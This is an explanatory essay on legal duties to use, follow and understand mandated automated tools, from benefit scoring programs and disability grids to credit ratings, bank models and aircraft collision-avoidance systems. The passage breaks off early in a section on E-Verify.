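# When the law requires an automated tool: duties to rely on its output and duties to understand it

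## How a law can bind someone to a machine's output, and what it can mean to understand one

A *mandated tool* is one that a statute, a regulation or a binding instruction requires someone to use when making a decision. It may be a printed table, a formula, a credit score, a computer program or an AI model. Benefits officials, judges, banks, employers and pilots have all had to use such tools. Other rules require many of them to give reasons, exercise their own judgment or know how their equipment works. The two kinds of duty are easy to reconcile when the tool is simple, but they conflict when the law requires someone to act on an output that nobody in the office can explain.

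In a hypothetical case, a state pays a monthly supplement to people too disabled to work full time. Its statute requires caseworkers to enter each recipient's medical and household details into a scoring program once a year, and anyone who scores below 50 loses the money. A woman with a spinal condition scored 58 last year and 44 this year. Her caseworker, who has known her for six years and has read the new medical report, thinks her condition is, if anything, worse. He checks the entries and finds no mistake. The screen shows only the score, his supervisor doesn't know how the program calculated it, and the company that sold the program to the state treats the formula as a trade secret.

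The caseworker's legal options now depend on how strictly the statute binds him, and the woman's depend on what a court would accept as an explanation.

### How strictly a law can bind

Some laws require a machine to be installed but don't require anyone to use it. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) set out the history of an American example for the U.S. Supreme Court. A 1977 car-safety rule ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts. By 1981 the makers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, but people could easily detach most of those belts and leave them off. An earlier version of the rule had let carmakers comply by fitting an interlock that kept the car from starting until someone connected the belts, so the machine's output determined whether the car would start. The public disliked this so much that in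 1974 Congress barred safety standards from relying on interlocks.

Most mandated tools fall somewhere between the detachable belt and the interlock. Under a *duty to use*, the caseworker must run the program but may then decide as he thinks best. A stricter version also requires him to write down his reasons whenever he departs from the score. The decision is still formally his, but he can avoid an afternoon's work by agreeing with the score. This adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under a *duty to follow*, he must act on the output, with no exceptions or only narrow ones. Such a law may name someone who can *override* the tool, or replace its output with their own decision, and how strict the law is in practice depends largely on who that person is and how busy they are. A law can go further and treat the output as the decision, so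 that the program stops the payment and prints the letter with no human act in between.

The invented statute's text makes the duty to follow plain, but a law's text is often a poor guide to whether software binds the people who use it. The U.S. Social Security Administration once changed the software that its disability adjudicators use so that they could no longer inadvertently base a determination on one particular numbered rule. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the agency did this through a system setting and did not amend the regulation. The change may well have prevented mistakes, but a lawyer who read only the regulation would not have found it.

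A tool's official description can mislead in the same way. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used a program called HART to "help" custody officers decide which arrested people could enter a rehabilitation scheme instead of facing prosecution. According to *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023), only people the program rated a moderate risk were eligible. So when it rated someone a high risk, the officer was closer to having a duty to follow the rating than to getting help with a decision.

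### Four things "understanding" can mean

A *duty to understand* is a legal duty to know, check or be able to explain how a tool works or why it gave a particular output. The phrase covers at least four kinds of knowledge, and a person can have any one without the others.

Knowledge of the general method is the easiest kind to supply. HART's method is public because a senior Durham official described it in a master's thesis. HART used 34 facts about the arrested person, drew on five years of custody records, and combined many decision trees (a "random forest") to forecast whether that person would commit an offence within two years. This description does not explain why HART rated a particular person high risk. Yeung and Harkens could not establish whether custody officers received any explanation with the forecast.

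*Individual reasons* explain why this person received this result. *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court decision that the Social Security Administration republished as *SSR 76-23c* (1976), records a good example from the disability file of a man named Eldridge. In 1972, a state agency wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. The agency said that his diabetes was under control, that his back movements were not severely restricted, and that he no longer had emotional problems that would keep him from all suitable work. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. He could dispute the letter because it contained claims about him that might be false, while the woman with the score of 44 has no comparable claims to dispute.

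*Validation* means testing whether a tool's outputs are accurate for the people it is used on and the purpose it is used for. People can and do rely on validated instruments without knowing how they work. The legal scholar Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, gives the example of an official who fines a food company for storing perishable food too warm. The official does not need to know how a thermometer works, only that it reports temperatures accurately.

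The analogy is good up to a point, but temperature is unusually easy to check, because anyone who doubts one thermometer can use another. A forecast of what a person will do if released cannot be checked this way if the authorities detain that person, and Yeung and Harkens point out that the historical data contain no outcomes for people kept in custody. The standard for checking a tool can also be wrong. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, describes validation as comparing the program's results with those of the existing process. If the existing process was bad at spotting arthritis of the spine, a program could match its results perfectly and be just as bad.

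A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the builders preferred. HART's designers thought it was worse to rate a dangerous person harmless than to rate a harmless person dangerous, so they deliberately made wrong "high" ratings more likely. That choice affected who would bear the tool's errors, and Yeung and Harkens object that it disregards the presumption of innocence.

The remaining sense of understanding is the ability to recompute the result. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, an essay on environmental and health regulation, recommends publishing code and data so that outsiders can reproduce a tool's outputs and test its parts separately. Recomputing catches errors that the other kinds of understanding miss, such as a corrupted file, an outdated version or a mistyped weight. It doesn't establish that the formula was sensible. If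 the woman's lawyer reran the program and got 44 again, he would know that the state had applied its formula correctly, but he might still be unable to explain the score to her. With the code, he could at least change one entry at a time and see how the score changed, which often reveals a missing reason.

### What can follow, and who bears it

Suppose she goes to court and the state cannot explain the 44. If she wins, the most common result is that the court annuls the decision through *judicial review*, its examination of whether a public decision was lawful. The agency bears the consequence, which may be slight. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that the car-safety agency had not adequately explained why it dropped the automatic-restraint rule. The agency then had to consider the matter further, keep the rule, or amend it in a way its own analysis supported. The court awarded no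 money. An agency in that position can sometimes reach the same result again with better reasons.

A court can also declare the tool itself unlawful. A Dutch court did this with SyRI, a system that flagged people for welfare-fraud investigation, and the authorities could no longer use it. Such an order helps everyone the tool might have scored later, but it does not by itself compensate the people already scored.

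Compensation varies widely. A benefits claimant who wins usually gets the withheld payments, which the government already owed. Damages for harm suffered in the meantime, such as an eviction, need a further legal basis. The sums can be larger where software has done graver harm. For example, defective accounting software built by Fujitsu led to wrongful convictions of British Post Office workers, and interim payments of up to £100,000 followed. A private user such as a bank or an employer may have to pay from its own funds, generally for carelessness or breach of a statute. A vendor may also owe damages under its contract with the user or, in some circumstances, under *strict liability*, which makes it liable for a result even if no one was careless.

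Regulators can also act, without the injured person having to sue. The UK's Information Commissioner issued an enforcement notice against the Metropolitan Police over the Gangs Matrix, a database that gave people "harm scores" for gang violence. An enforcement notice compels an organisation to change its practice, and other powers allow fines. Both are directed at the organisation that used the tool, and seldom at the officer who read its output.

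In some cases there is no remedy against anyone. The Social Security statute quoted in *Mathews* barred claimants from suing the government, its officers or its employees in the ordinary way to recover on a benefits claim, and left them with a review of the agency's final decision. A *safe harbour*, a rule that protects from liability anyone who relied on the tool in good faith, can similarly block claims against a private user. These protections might add up. The caseworker obeyed the statute, the agency bought the program that the statute called for, and the vendor promised the state that the program would be accurate on average but made no promise to the woman. If each of those is a complete defence, she bears the loss herself.

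### What the courts require of officials

In the United States her strongest claim would probably rest on *due process*, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away liberty, property or an established benefit. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). When a caseworker and a supervisor proposed to end someone's welfare payments, New York City sent the recipient a letter with reasons and gave them seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could write to that official but could not appear before him. The Court held that this was not enough for people who depended on the money for food and rent. Before the payments stop, they must have notice detailing the reasons, a chance to speak and to cross-examine witnesses against them, and an impartial decision maker. The decision maker should "state the reasons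 for his determination and indicate the evidence ...", but need not write a full opinion.

The Court did not object to the city's notice itself, because the letter came with a personal conference at which a caseworker told the recipient the legal and factual grounds for doubt. This arrangement assumed that the caseworker knew those grounds and that the dispute was about facts. In a footnote, the Court left open what procedure the Constitution requires when the parties dispute no facts. A person who accepts every entry in her file but objects to the formula may be in that position.

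Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the majority's weighing of interests did not show how the Court would balance them in future cases. Six years later *Mathews* supplied a test, and Eldridge lost under it. Judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, and the evidence was mostly doctors' reports. The Court therefore allowed payments to stop before a full hearing, although it accepted that a final decision took more than a year. The parties disagreed about how often the agency erred, citing reversal rates from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions. The Court treated such figures as relevant but not controlling.

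Coglianese thinks that algorithms would pass this test fairly easily wherever an agency can show that they reduce error and cost. The opinion gives him some support, since it considers the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency whose tool is right more often than its old caseworkers has a good argument, even if the tool is badly wrong about one woman's spine. But the procedure that the Court approved in 1976 already gave Eldridge a statement of reasons, a summary of the evidence and access to his whole file, and the Court relied on all of these when it held that he needed no earlier hearing. Citing *Mathews* to justify giving someone only a number therefore leaves out much of what supported the Court's conclusion. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees a more basic problem, which is that opaque correlations threaten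 the administrative law principle that people should be judged individually.

American courts also set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, and states have their own versions of the Act. Under *State Farm*, the agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts it found to the choice it made. The court may not supply a missing reason itself. Coglianese expects agencies to meet this standard by describing the type of algorithm and its objective, showing that they considered the key design options, and proving through audits that the program works as intended. They would not need to give reasons for individual results. This forecast is plausible, given how far American judges defer to agencies on technical questions. The Knight Institute essay is more critical of the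 result and argues that the law sometimes rewards agencies for using opaque tools. Under the federal Act, members of the public can comment on a proposed rule and later sue if the agency dismisses their objections without proper consideration, but few can write a specific objection to a model they cannot understand.

This kind of review may weaken. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, notes that the Supreme Court still treated the duty as important in 2024 and relied on the related duty to explain a change of position in a unanimous 2025 decision. He also thinks that a Court committed to statutory text could make a good case for overruling *State Farm*, since the Act never defines "arbitrary". In 1935 the Court had upheld agency action solely because a lawyer later offered a plausible justification for it.

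English law addresses this through a duty to give reasons. Yeung and Harkens use the House of Lords decision in *Doody* (1993) to derive a right to reasons for public decisions with significant adverse effects. They conclude that authorities should not use tools, such as deep neural networks, that cannot be explained even functionally. The amount of explanation that fairness requires depends on what is at stake, so their conclusion is stronger for decisions about detention than for decisions about parking permits.

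Courts in Britain, Canada and other Commonwealth countries apply a further rule that bears most directly on the caseworker. An official to whom the legislature has given a discretion must actually exercise it. The official may have a policy, but must stay open to the exceptional case and may not simply do what some other body says. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm has no discretion of its own but can reduce the discretion that the legislature and the public expect officials to use. The related British principle against delegation took shape in the 1940s to suit a large modern administration, and Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, describes how it came to permit a great deal of delegation. The United States has a loosely related constitutional objection to handing public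 power to private parties. Coglianese thinks this objection does not fit algorithms, provided their operators answer to the public, because algorithms have no selfish interests and pursue whatever objective the operators define. That condition is somewhat harder to meet when a vendor keeps the formula secret.

Under the statute, anyone who scores below 50 loses the money. The Commonwealth rule protects a discretion that the legislature has conferred, and here it conferred none, so the caseworker doesn't break the rule by following the score. He would break it if the statute required him to decide "having regard to" the score and he treated 44 as the end of the matter. The other objections are weaker for the same reason. His stated reason, that she scored 44 and the law fixes the line at 50, is true and legally complete, though it doesn't help her. He made no choice that a court could call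 arbitrary. She can challenge the choice of program instead if the statute left it to the agency, but not if the legislature named the program itself, because arbitrariness review applies to agencies and not legislatures.

She could still show that an entry was false, or that the state ran a different version of the program from the one the law prescribes. In the United States, she could also argue that the statute itself denies due process, but she would need evidence of how often the program errs and which errors a further safeguard would catch. The agency and the vendor hold most of that evidence.

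## Disability tables, official models and credit ratings, 1936 to 2013

Unlike the woman with the score of 44, who could not find out how the program reached it, an American who claimed disability benefits after 1978 could often look up the result in a printed table. Federal law pays these benefits only to people who can do neither their old job nor any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Before 1978, a vocational expert usually testified at the hearing about which jobs a claimant could still do. Critics found that the experts treated similar claimants inconsistently, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services replaced much of their testimony with tables that the Social Security Administration (2024) also calls "the grids".

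### One row of the grid

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, applied for disability benefits in 1979. Her claim led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983). The administrative law judge found that she was 52, which put her in the group "closely approaching advanced age" (50 to 54); had a limited education but could read; had done unskilled work; and could no longer work as a maid but could still do "light work", which means lifting up to 20 pounds at a time and up to 10 pounds often. These findings matched the table row for Rule 202.10, which gives the result "Not disabled", and the judge did not have to name any job she could do.

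Each finding mattered a great deal. The current version of the grid, the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*, gives these answers if one of them changes:

| Claimant | Rule | Directed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Age 52, limited education but literate, unskilled, can do light work | 202.10 | Not disabled |
| The same, but illiterate | 202.09 | Disabled |
| The same as the first row, but aged 55 | 202.01 | Disabled |
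| The same as the first row, but can do only sedentary work | 201.09 | Disabled |

In 1983 Rule 202.10 also covered only people who could communicate in English. Campbell, a native of Panama, spoke and wrote English with difficulty but read it fairly well.

The judge must follow the grid, but only at the last step. If the findings about a claimant match every criterion in a row, that row "directs a conclusion". The claimant may dispute each finding, and if one doesn't fit, no row applies and the judge must weigh all the facts. The grid also provides individual reasons of a kind, since "you are 52 and can lift 20 pounds" is a statement about Campbell that might be false.

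A federal appeals court had ruled for Campbell because nobody had identified a specific job that she could do, which left her no real chance to show that she couldn't do it. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that deciding what Campbell could do required evidence at a hearing, but that the Secretary could settle the number of jobs in the national economy once, in a published regulation, because that number is the same for every claimant. In the Court's view, the rulemaking had already tested those facts fairly, and the hearing let claimants show that a row of the tables did not describe them. The justices also considered the caseload. Americans filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal year 1981, and more than a quarter of a million of them required a hearing.

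This reasoning applies better to job counts than to the rest of the table. The same light jobs exist for workers aged 54 and 55, yet turning 55 can change the table's result. The age line reflects a judgment about how easily older people adapt to new work, and one appeals court had already held that the guidelines' treatment of age was arbitrary. The Supreme Court noted that Campbell's case did not raise the issue.

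A public table also doesn't help much if the findings that go into it are poor. Campbell had no lawyer, and Justice Marshall pointed out that the judge never told her what "light work" meant, although her claim depended on it. One doctor wrote, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work". Another wrote that she could lift no more than 10 pounds, but the judge dismissed that report as "without basis". When she said that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, the judge did not ask how much she could lift. Marshall would have sent the case back. Justice Brennan joined the majority but criticised the hearing in similar terms.

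The agency later found Campbell disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional complications that had not been explored at the original hearing. That decision did not give her benefits for the earlier period, and the Supreme Court's ruling left her without any. Anyone could have checked the table in a minute, but doing so would not have exposed the hearing's failings.

### Models that stand in for measurements

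Regulators cannot measure the pollution from a power station before it is built, so the US Clean Air Act relies on computer models. Since 1977 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to specify which models to use under which conditions. The agency may adjust a model for unusual terrain or weather, but only after notice and a chance for a public hearing. A typical model uses a plant's emission rate, the height of its chimney and the local weather to calculate how much of a pollutant will reach the ground. An engineer can follow the calculation, even if the plant's neighbours can't. In the simplest versions, doubling the emissions doubles the predicted concentration, and doubling the wind speed halves it.

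US appeals courts have mostly let the EPA choose its models, on certain conditions. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. expected the agency to disclose its assumptions and data, consider public comments on them and admit uncertainty. The agency also had to keep responsibility for the decision and not leave it to the computer. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the same court held that an agency must explain its model's assumptions and defend the method fully if challenged. The court would reject a model that bore no rational relationship to the reality it was meant to represent, but it did not expect the model to be perfect.

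The EPA has sometimes failed to meet even this low standard. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the agency lost because it had applied a generic air-dispersion model to an industrial chemical whose known behaviour didn't fit the model. In *Ohio v. EPA* (1986), another appeals court rejected the agency's use of a model to set sulphur dioxide limits for two power plants, because the agency had not adequately tested the model's reliability at those sites. The challengers in these cases could compare the model with facts from outside it, and a chemical company or a state government can afford the experts to do that. The Knight Institute essay warns that less wealthy groups may hit a "computational wall" that keeps them from reaching the policy choices inside a model. It treats machine learning as a harder version of this problem, because subject experts write the rules of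 a traditional model, whereas a machine-learning system derives its rules from data.

English judges considered the more practical question of whether critics may run the model themselves. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which appraises treatments for the National Health Service, had relied on an economic model when it restricted a group of Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderately severe disease. NICE gave Eisai, the maker of one of the drugs, a version it could read but not run with different inputs. According to the legal database Casemine, Eisai lost its fairness argument in the High Court and pursued only that argument on appeal.

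The Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai in 2008. According to the Legal Action Group's summary of the judgment, the model was central to the appraisal, and Eisai needed a fully executable copy to make any criticisms it might have. NICE's objections about extra time and cost did not outweigh this. Lord Justice Richards wrote that courts should be "very slow to allow administrative considerations of this kind" to prevent release. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reported that the judges ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it was consulting, who then had 42 days to respond. After the House of Lords refused NICE permission to appeal, NICE accepted that it must release such models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

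The ruling gave Eisai the means to criticise the model but left NICE free to reach the same view of the drug. Brasted and Dedman point out in *A model consultation?* that the ruling rested on ordinary principles of fair consultation. It is therefore useful beyond medicine, though it helps people whom a public body is consulting more directly than it helps someone who has just received a score.

### Credit ratings as law

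The disability grid and the EPA's models came from public authorities, but in 1936 an American bank regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, tied a legal rule to the opinions of private companies. The rule barred banks from buying bonds that were mainly speculative. It referred banks to "recognized rating manuals", in which companies such as Moody's graded bonds by the risk that the borrower would not repay. If a bond's eligibility was in doubt, at least two manuals had to support it.

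Other regulators also began to write credit ratings into their rules. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from agencies it recognised. Later rules used ratings to limit what money-market funds could buy and to set how much capital banks needed. A downgrade could therefore oblige an institution to sell a bond or raise money, whatever its own staff thought of the borrower. Nobody had tested the agencies' methods in a public rulemaking. By the 2000s, the companies that issued the bonds usually paid for the ratings.

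De Bruyne (2016), in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, writes that incorrect ratings of complex securities contributed to the collapse of the US subprime mortgage market, which led to the financial crisis of 2008. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA (its highest grade) in 2006 were later downgraded.

Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered every federal agency to review its rules, remove references to credit ratings and substitute its own standards of creditworthiness. The Comptroller's office then rewrote the successor to the 1936 rule. A bank may still read a rating, but it must decide for itself whether the issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments.

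An EU regulation of 2013 likewise requires financial institutions to make their own credit assessments and forbids them to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. But the EU, unlike the United States, kept ratings in its capital rules. A European bank that uses the standard method and has chosen a rating agency must use that agency's grades in its capital calculation, even though it may not rely on them alone when it judges a borrower. The two duties are compatible because they apply to different decisions, but a bank may have to calculate its capital using a rating it disagrees with.

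### An unchecked number in Australia

Credit rating agencies had long described their ratings as opinions, which made it hard to sue over them. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), Justice Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia held an agency liable for the AAA rating it had given a financial product. The investors, 13 councils in New South Wales, were not legally required to buy the product. They relied on the rating because they had no practical way to calculate the risk themselves.

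ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, invented the product in 2006. Investors in effect sold insurance against defaults by companies on two credit indices. They collected premiums and also gained or lost as the market price of that insurance, the "credit spread", moved. Their exposure could reach 15 times their investment. After losses the product increased its exposure, up to that limit, which the bank compared to doubling one's bets in a casino. If the product earned enough, it stopped taking risks. If its value fell below 10% of the original investment, it closed and the investors lost nearly everything.

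Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated the product by simulation, generally using 100,000 runs, each with a randomly generated path for credit spreads over ten years. To earn AAA, the product had to default in fewer than 0.728% of runs, or 728 out of 100,000. The paths were random, but a few fixed inputs constrained them: the starting spread, the average to which spreads tended to return, the speed of that return and the volatility. Volatility controlled how far spreads could move at any moment, and higher volatility led to more defaults.

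ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how the agency would model the product. The bank worked out inputs that would produce AAA and pressed S&P to adopt them. S&P had used a volatility of 35% for another product based on the same indices, but at 35% the new product would not reach AAA with the bank's other inputs. The bank then told S&P in five written communications that the indices' actual average volatility had been 15%, when it had been 28% or 29%. S&P believed the bank and never calculated the figure, although it could easily have done so.

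S&P's committee did resist another of the bank's inputs, a long-run average spread of 1 percentage point. It instead assumed 0.4 points for one year and 0.8 for the other nine, and combined these spreads with the false 15% volatility. The product passed, but it would have failed if the lower spread had lasted two years, and Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year over two. She also found that S&P could not reasonably have given the AAA rating without the volatility error.

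Most of the case concerned later notes, whose rating had even less support. By October 2006 S&P had decided that volatility should be 25% rather than 15%, and ABN Amro had calculated the true figure as 29%. S&P nevertheless treated the new notes as a copy of an earlier issue and rated them AAA on 31 October without modelling them. A senior analyst at S&P wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model!"

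In the simulation, the product performed better when long-run spreads were higher, although higher spreads mean that investors see more risk of default. Nobody resolved this peculiarity, and Jagot could not determine whether the model was inadequate or the trading strategy really worked that way. S&P was negligent because a reasonably competent agency would have calculated the volatility and would not have given a AAA rating on these inputs. The court could establish this without fully explaining the model's output.

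The notes collapsed in the financial crisis. After S&P downgraded them in February 2008, Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which had sold them to the councils, could no longer keep its own notes under its investment policy. It sold them to its parent company at a loss of nearly A$16 million. The councils kept theirs until October 2008 and got back less than 10% of their money.

Jagot ordered S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each to bear a third of the councils' losses, and ordered S&P and ABN Amro to split LGFS's own loss equally. She rejected the argument that the councils had been careless themselves. Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* reports that an insurer had to cover LGFS's liability to the councils in full.

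On appeal in 2014, three judges upheld the findings of negligence and misleading conduct. They also took a narrow view of which claims a court may divide among defendants, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest*. InvestorDaily's *Federal Court rejects S&P appeal* (2014) reports that after the appeal, each of the three defendants was liable for 100% of the damages of 12 councils. A council could therefore seek the whole sum from any defendant able to pay, but could not collect its loss more than once.

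On appeal, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but denied that it owed investors a duty of care. According to *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014), S&P argued that it had no contract with the investors and did not know who they would be, and that liability would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees". The judges answered that S&P knew the size of the issue, knew there could be at most 80 investors, and did not expect any of them to repeat its analysis. The councils and LGFS could not "second-guess" the rating, so they were vulnerable to its faults.

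The complaint about guarantees is weak on these facts, because the volatility figure described the past and S&P could have looked it up. Clarke and Edwards make the better objection that the ruling may reward investors who do not try to assess risk, and they doubt that an English court would follow it. The EU's 2013 rules on rating agencies are stricter with investors, who can claim only if they reasonably relied on the rating and the agency broke the rules intentionally or through gross negligence.

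### Banks that must use their models and understand them

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, a supervisor may let a bank use its own models to help calculate the required amount. These models estimate how likely borrowers are to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if they did. If 1% of borrowers default each year and the bank loses 40% of each of those loans, it should expect to lose about €4,000 a year on every €1 million lent. A formula in the regulation uses such estimates to calculate how much capital the bank needs for years when losses are much higher than expected.

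Lower risk estimates reduce the capital a bank must hold, so the bank has a reason to underestimate its risk. The regulation therefore requires the internal ratings to play an essential role in the bank's real decisions, including loan approvals. Supervisors call this the "use test". A bank that builds an optimistic model for its supervisor must also use that model when it lends. The bank does not have to follow every rating. Staff may override one, but the bank must document when they can do so and who approves it, and must track how those loans perform.

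The same regulation also requires the board, or a committee of it, to have a general understanding of the rating systems and a detailed grasp of the reports about them. Senior managers need a good understanding of how the systems are designed and operate. Neither has to be able to explain why a particular borrower received a particular grade. The duties to rely on a model and to understand it support each other, since managers who lend on a model will see some of its failures and can act on them if they understand it. But the Bathurst evidence suggests that understanding is not enough, because S&P issued the rating even though several people there knew that something was wrong with it.

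American supervisors address that problem with "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes the idea. Three bank regulators issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new guidance, banks should understand a model's limitations, validate it, usually before first use, and compare its outputs with what later happens. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, they may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Even if a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still understand the model's design, data and performance.

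The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators planned to ask for information about such systems, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026).

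The Comptroller's office, now usually known as the OCC, was the first to act, issuing a framework for its bank examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses that name for what earlier law called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks might need stronger controls and more direct human oversight where a failure would do more harm, however simple or sophisticated the technology is. A basic rules-based agent that can initiate payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can therefore ask how well a bank understands its AI agent, but cannot cite the framework as a rule that the bank has broken.

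## Compulsory automated checks in cockpits, hiring and banking, 1996 to 2026

A bank manager who distrusts a credit model can spend weeks investigating it, but an airline crew has less than a minute between a collision warning and a possible collision. Aviation regulators had already ordered pilots to obey these warnings, even when a human controller contradicts them, by the time Congress removed credit ratings from federal rules after the financial crisis. American employers who check new workers against a federal database have a statutory promise of protection, but in 2025 the department that runs the database accused one employer of relying on it recklessly. Companies that screen customers against sanctions lists have much less protection and can be held liable for missed or false matches.

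### Why pilots must obey a collision warning

Most airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. The replies include altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from their timing. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. For two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, the estimate is 40 seconds.

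TCAS first gives a "traffic advisory", which warns the crew to look for another aircraft. If the danger continues, it gives a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that they don't send both aircraft in the same direction. Each unit transmits the direction it has selected, and the other selects the opposite one. If both select the same direction at once, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number switches.

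On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling them while his colleague rested, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. He noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, gives the sequence from the recorders:

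| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; crew starts down about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
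| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who was in a spare seat and had no official role on the flight, told the others that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The pilot at the controls pulled back for a moment, then pushed forward again as the controller repeated his instruction. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet and all 71 people died, including the Boeing's pilots, who had obeyed TCAS almost at once.

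The Tupolev crew's choice was less strange than it looks now, because the controller's instruction came first and the BFU found that the international and national rules and the manufacturer's and airlines' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS could not work without a clear rule. The BFU wrote, in a passage that FlightGlobal reproduces, that the system's philosophy provides "only one procedure" after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted the BFU's criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007.

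The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, tightened its procedures in 2003, and the EU's rules of the air now impose the same duties. A pilot must follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has ordered something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The American regulation on controllers' clearances permits pilots to depart from a clearance to follow an advisory but does not itself require them to.

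This is close to blind obedience, and an obvious defence of it is that crews have little time. The exchange between the Tupolev's copilot and instructor used up about four of their remaining 36 seconds. The need for coordination is probably a better defence. A captain who sees the other aircraft and sensibly decides to descend can still cause a collision, because the other crew's instruction is based on him climbing. By contrast, a benefits official who overrides one claimant's score doesn't make anyone else's score wrong.

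Engineers can also validate TCAS unusually well. They can run the software on huge numbers of simulated encounters, based on radar records of real traffic, and compare the number of collisions with and without it. Everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Pilots need to know in general how TCAS works, but they don't need to know the reasons for a particular advisory before they act on it. Investigators can work those out afterwards from the recorders.

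Despite all this testing, the version of TCAS on both aircraft had a gap. It could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but it did not do so when both aircraft stayed close to the same height as they descended. A later version can, and the EU made it compulsory on existing airliners from December 2015. Engineers designed that version to handle a crew that disobeyed, even though regulators required every crew to obey.

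### A safe harbour for employers

American employers may not knowingly hire anyone without permission to work. For each new worker, they complete a federal form, the I-9, and inspect documents such as a passport or work permit. E-Verify then compares details from the form with government records. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs E-Verify, says answers usually take three to five seconds, according to Woods Rogers' *DHS Contradictions on E-Verify Causing Uncertainty for Employers*.

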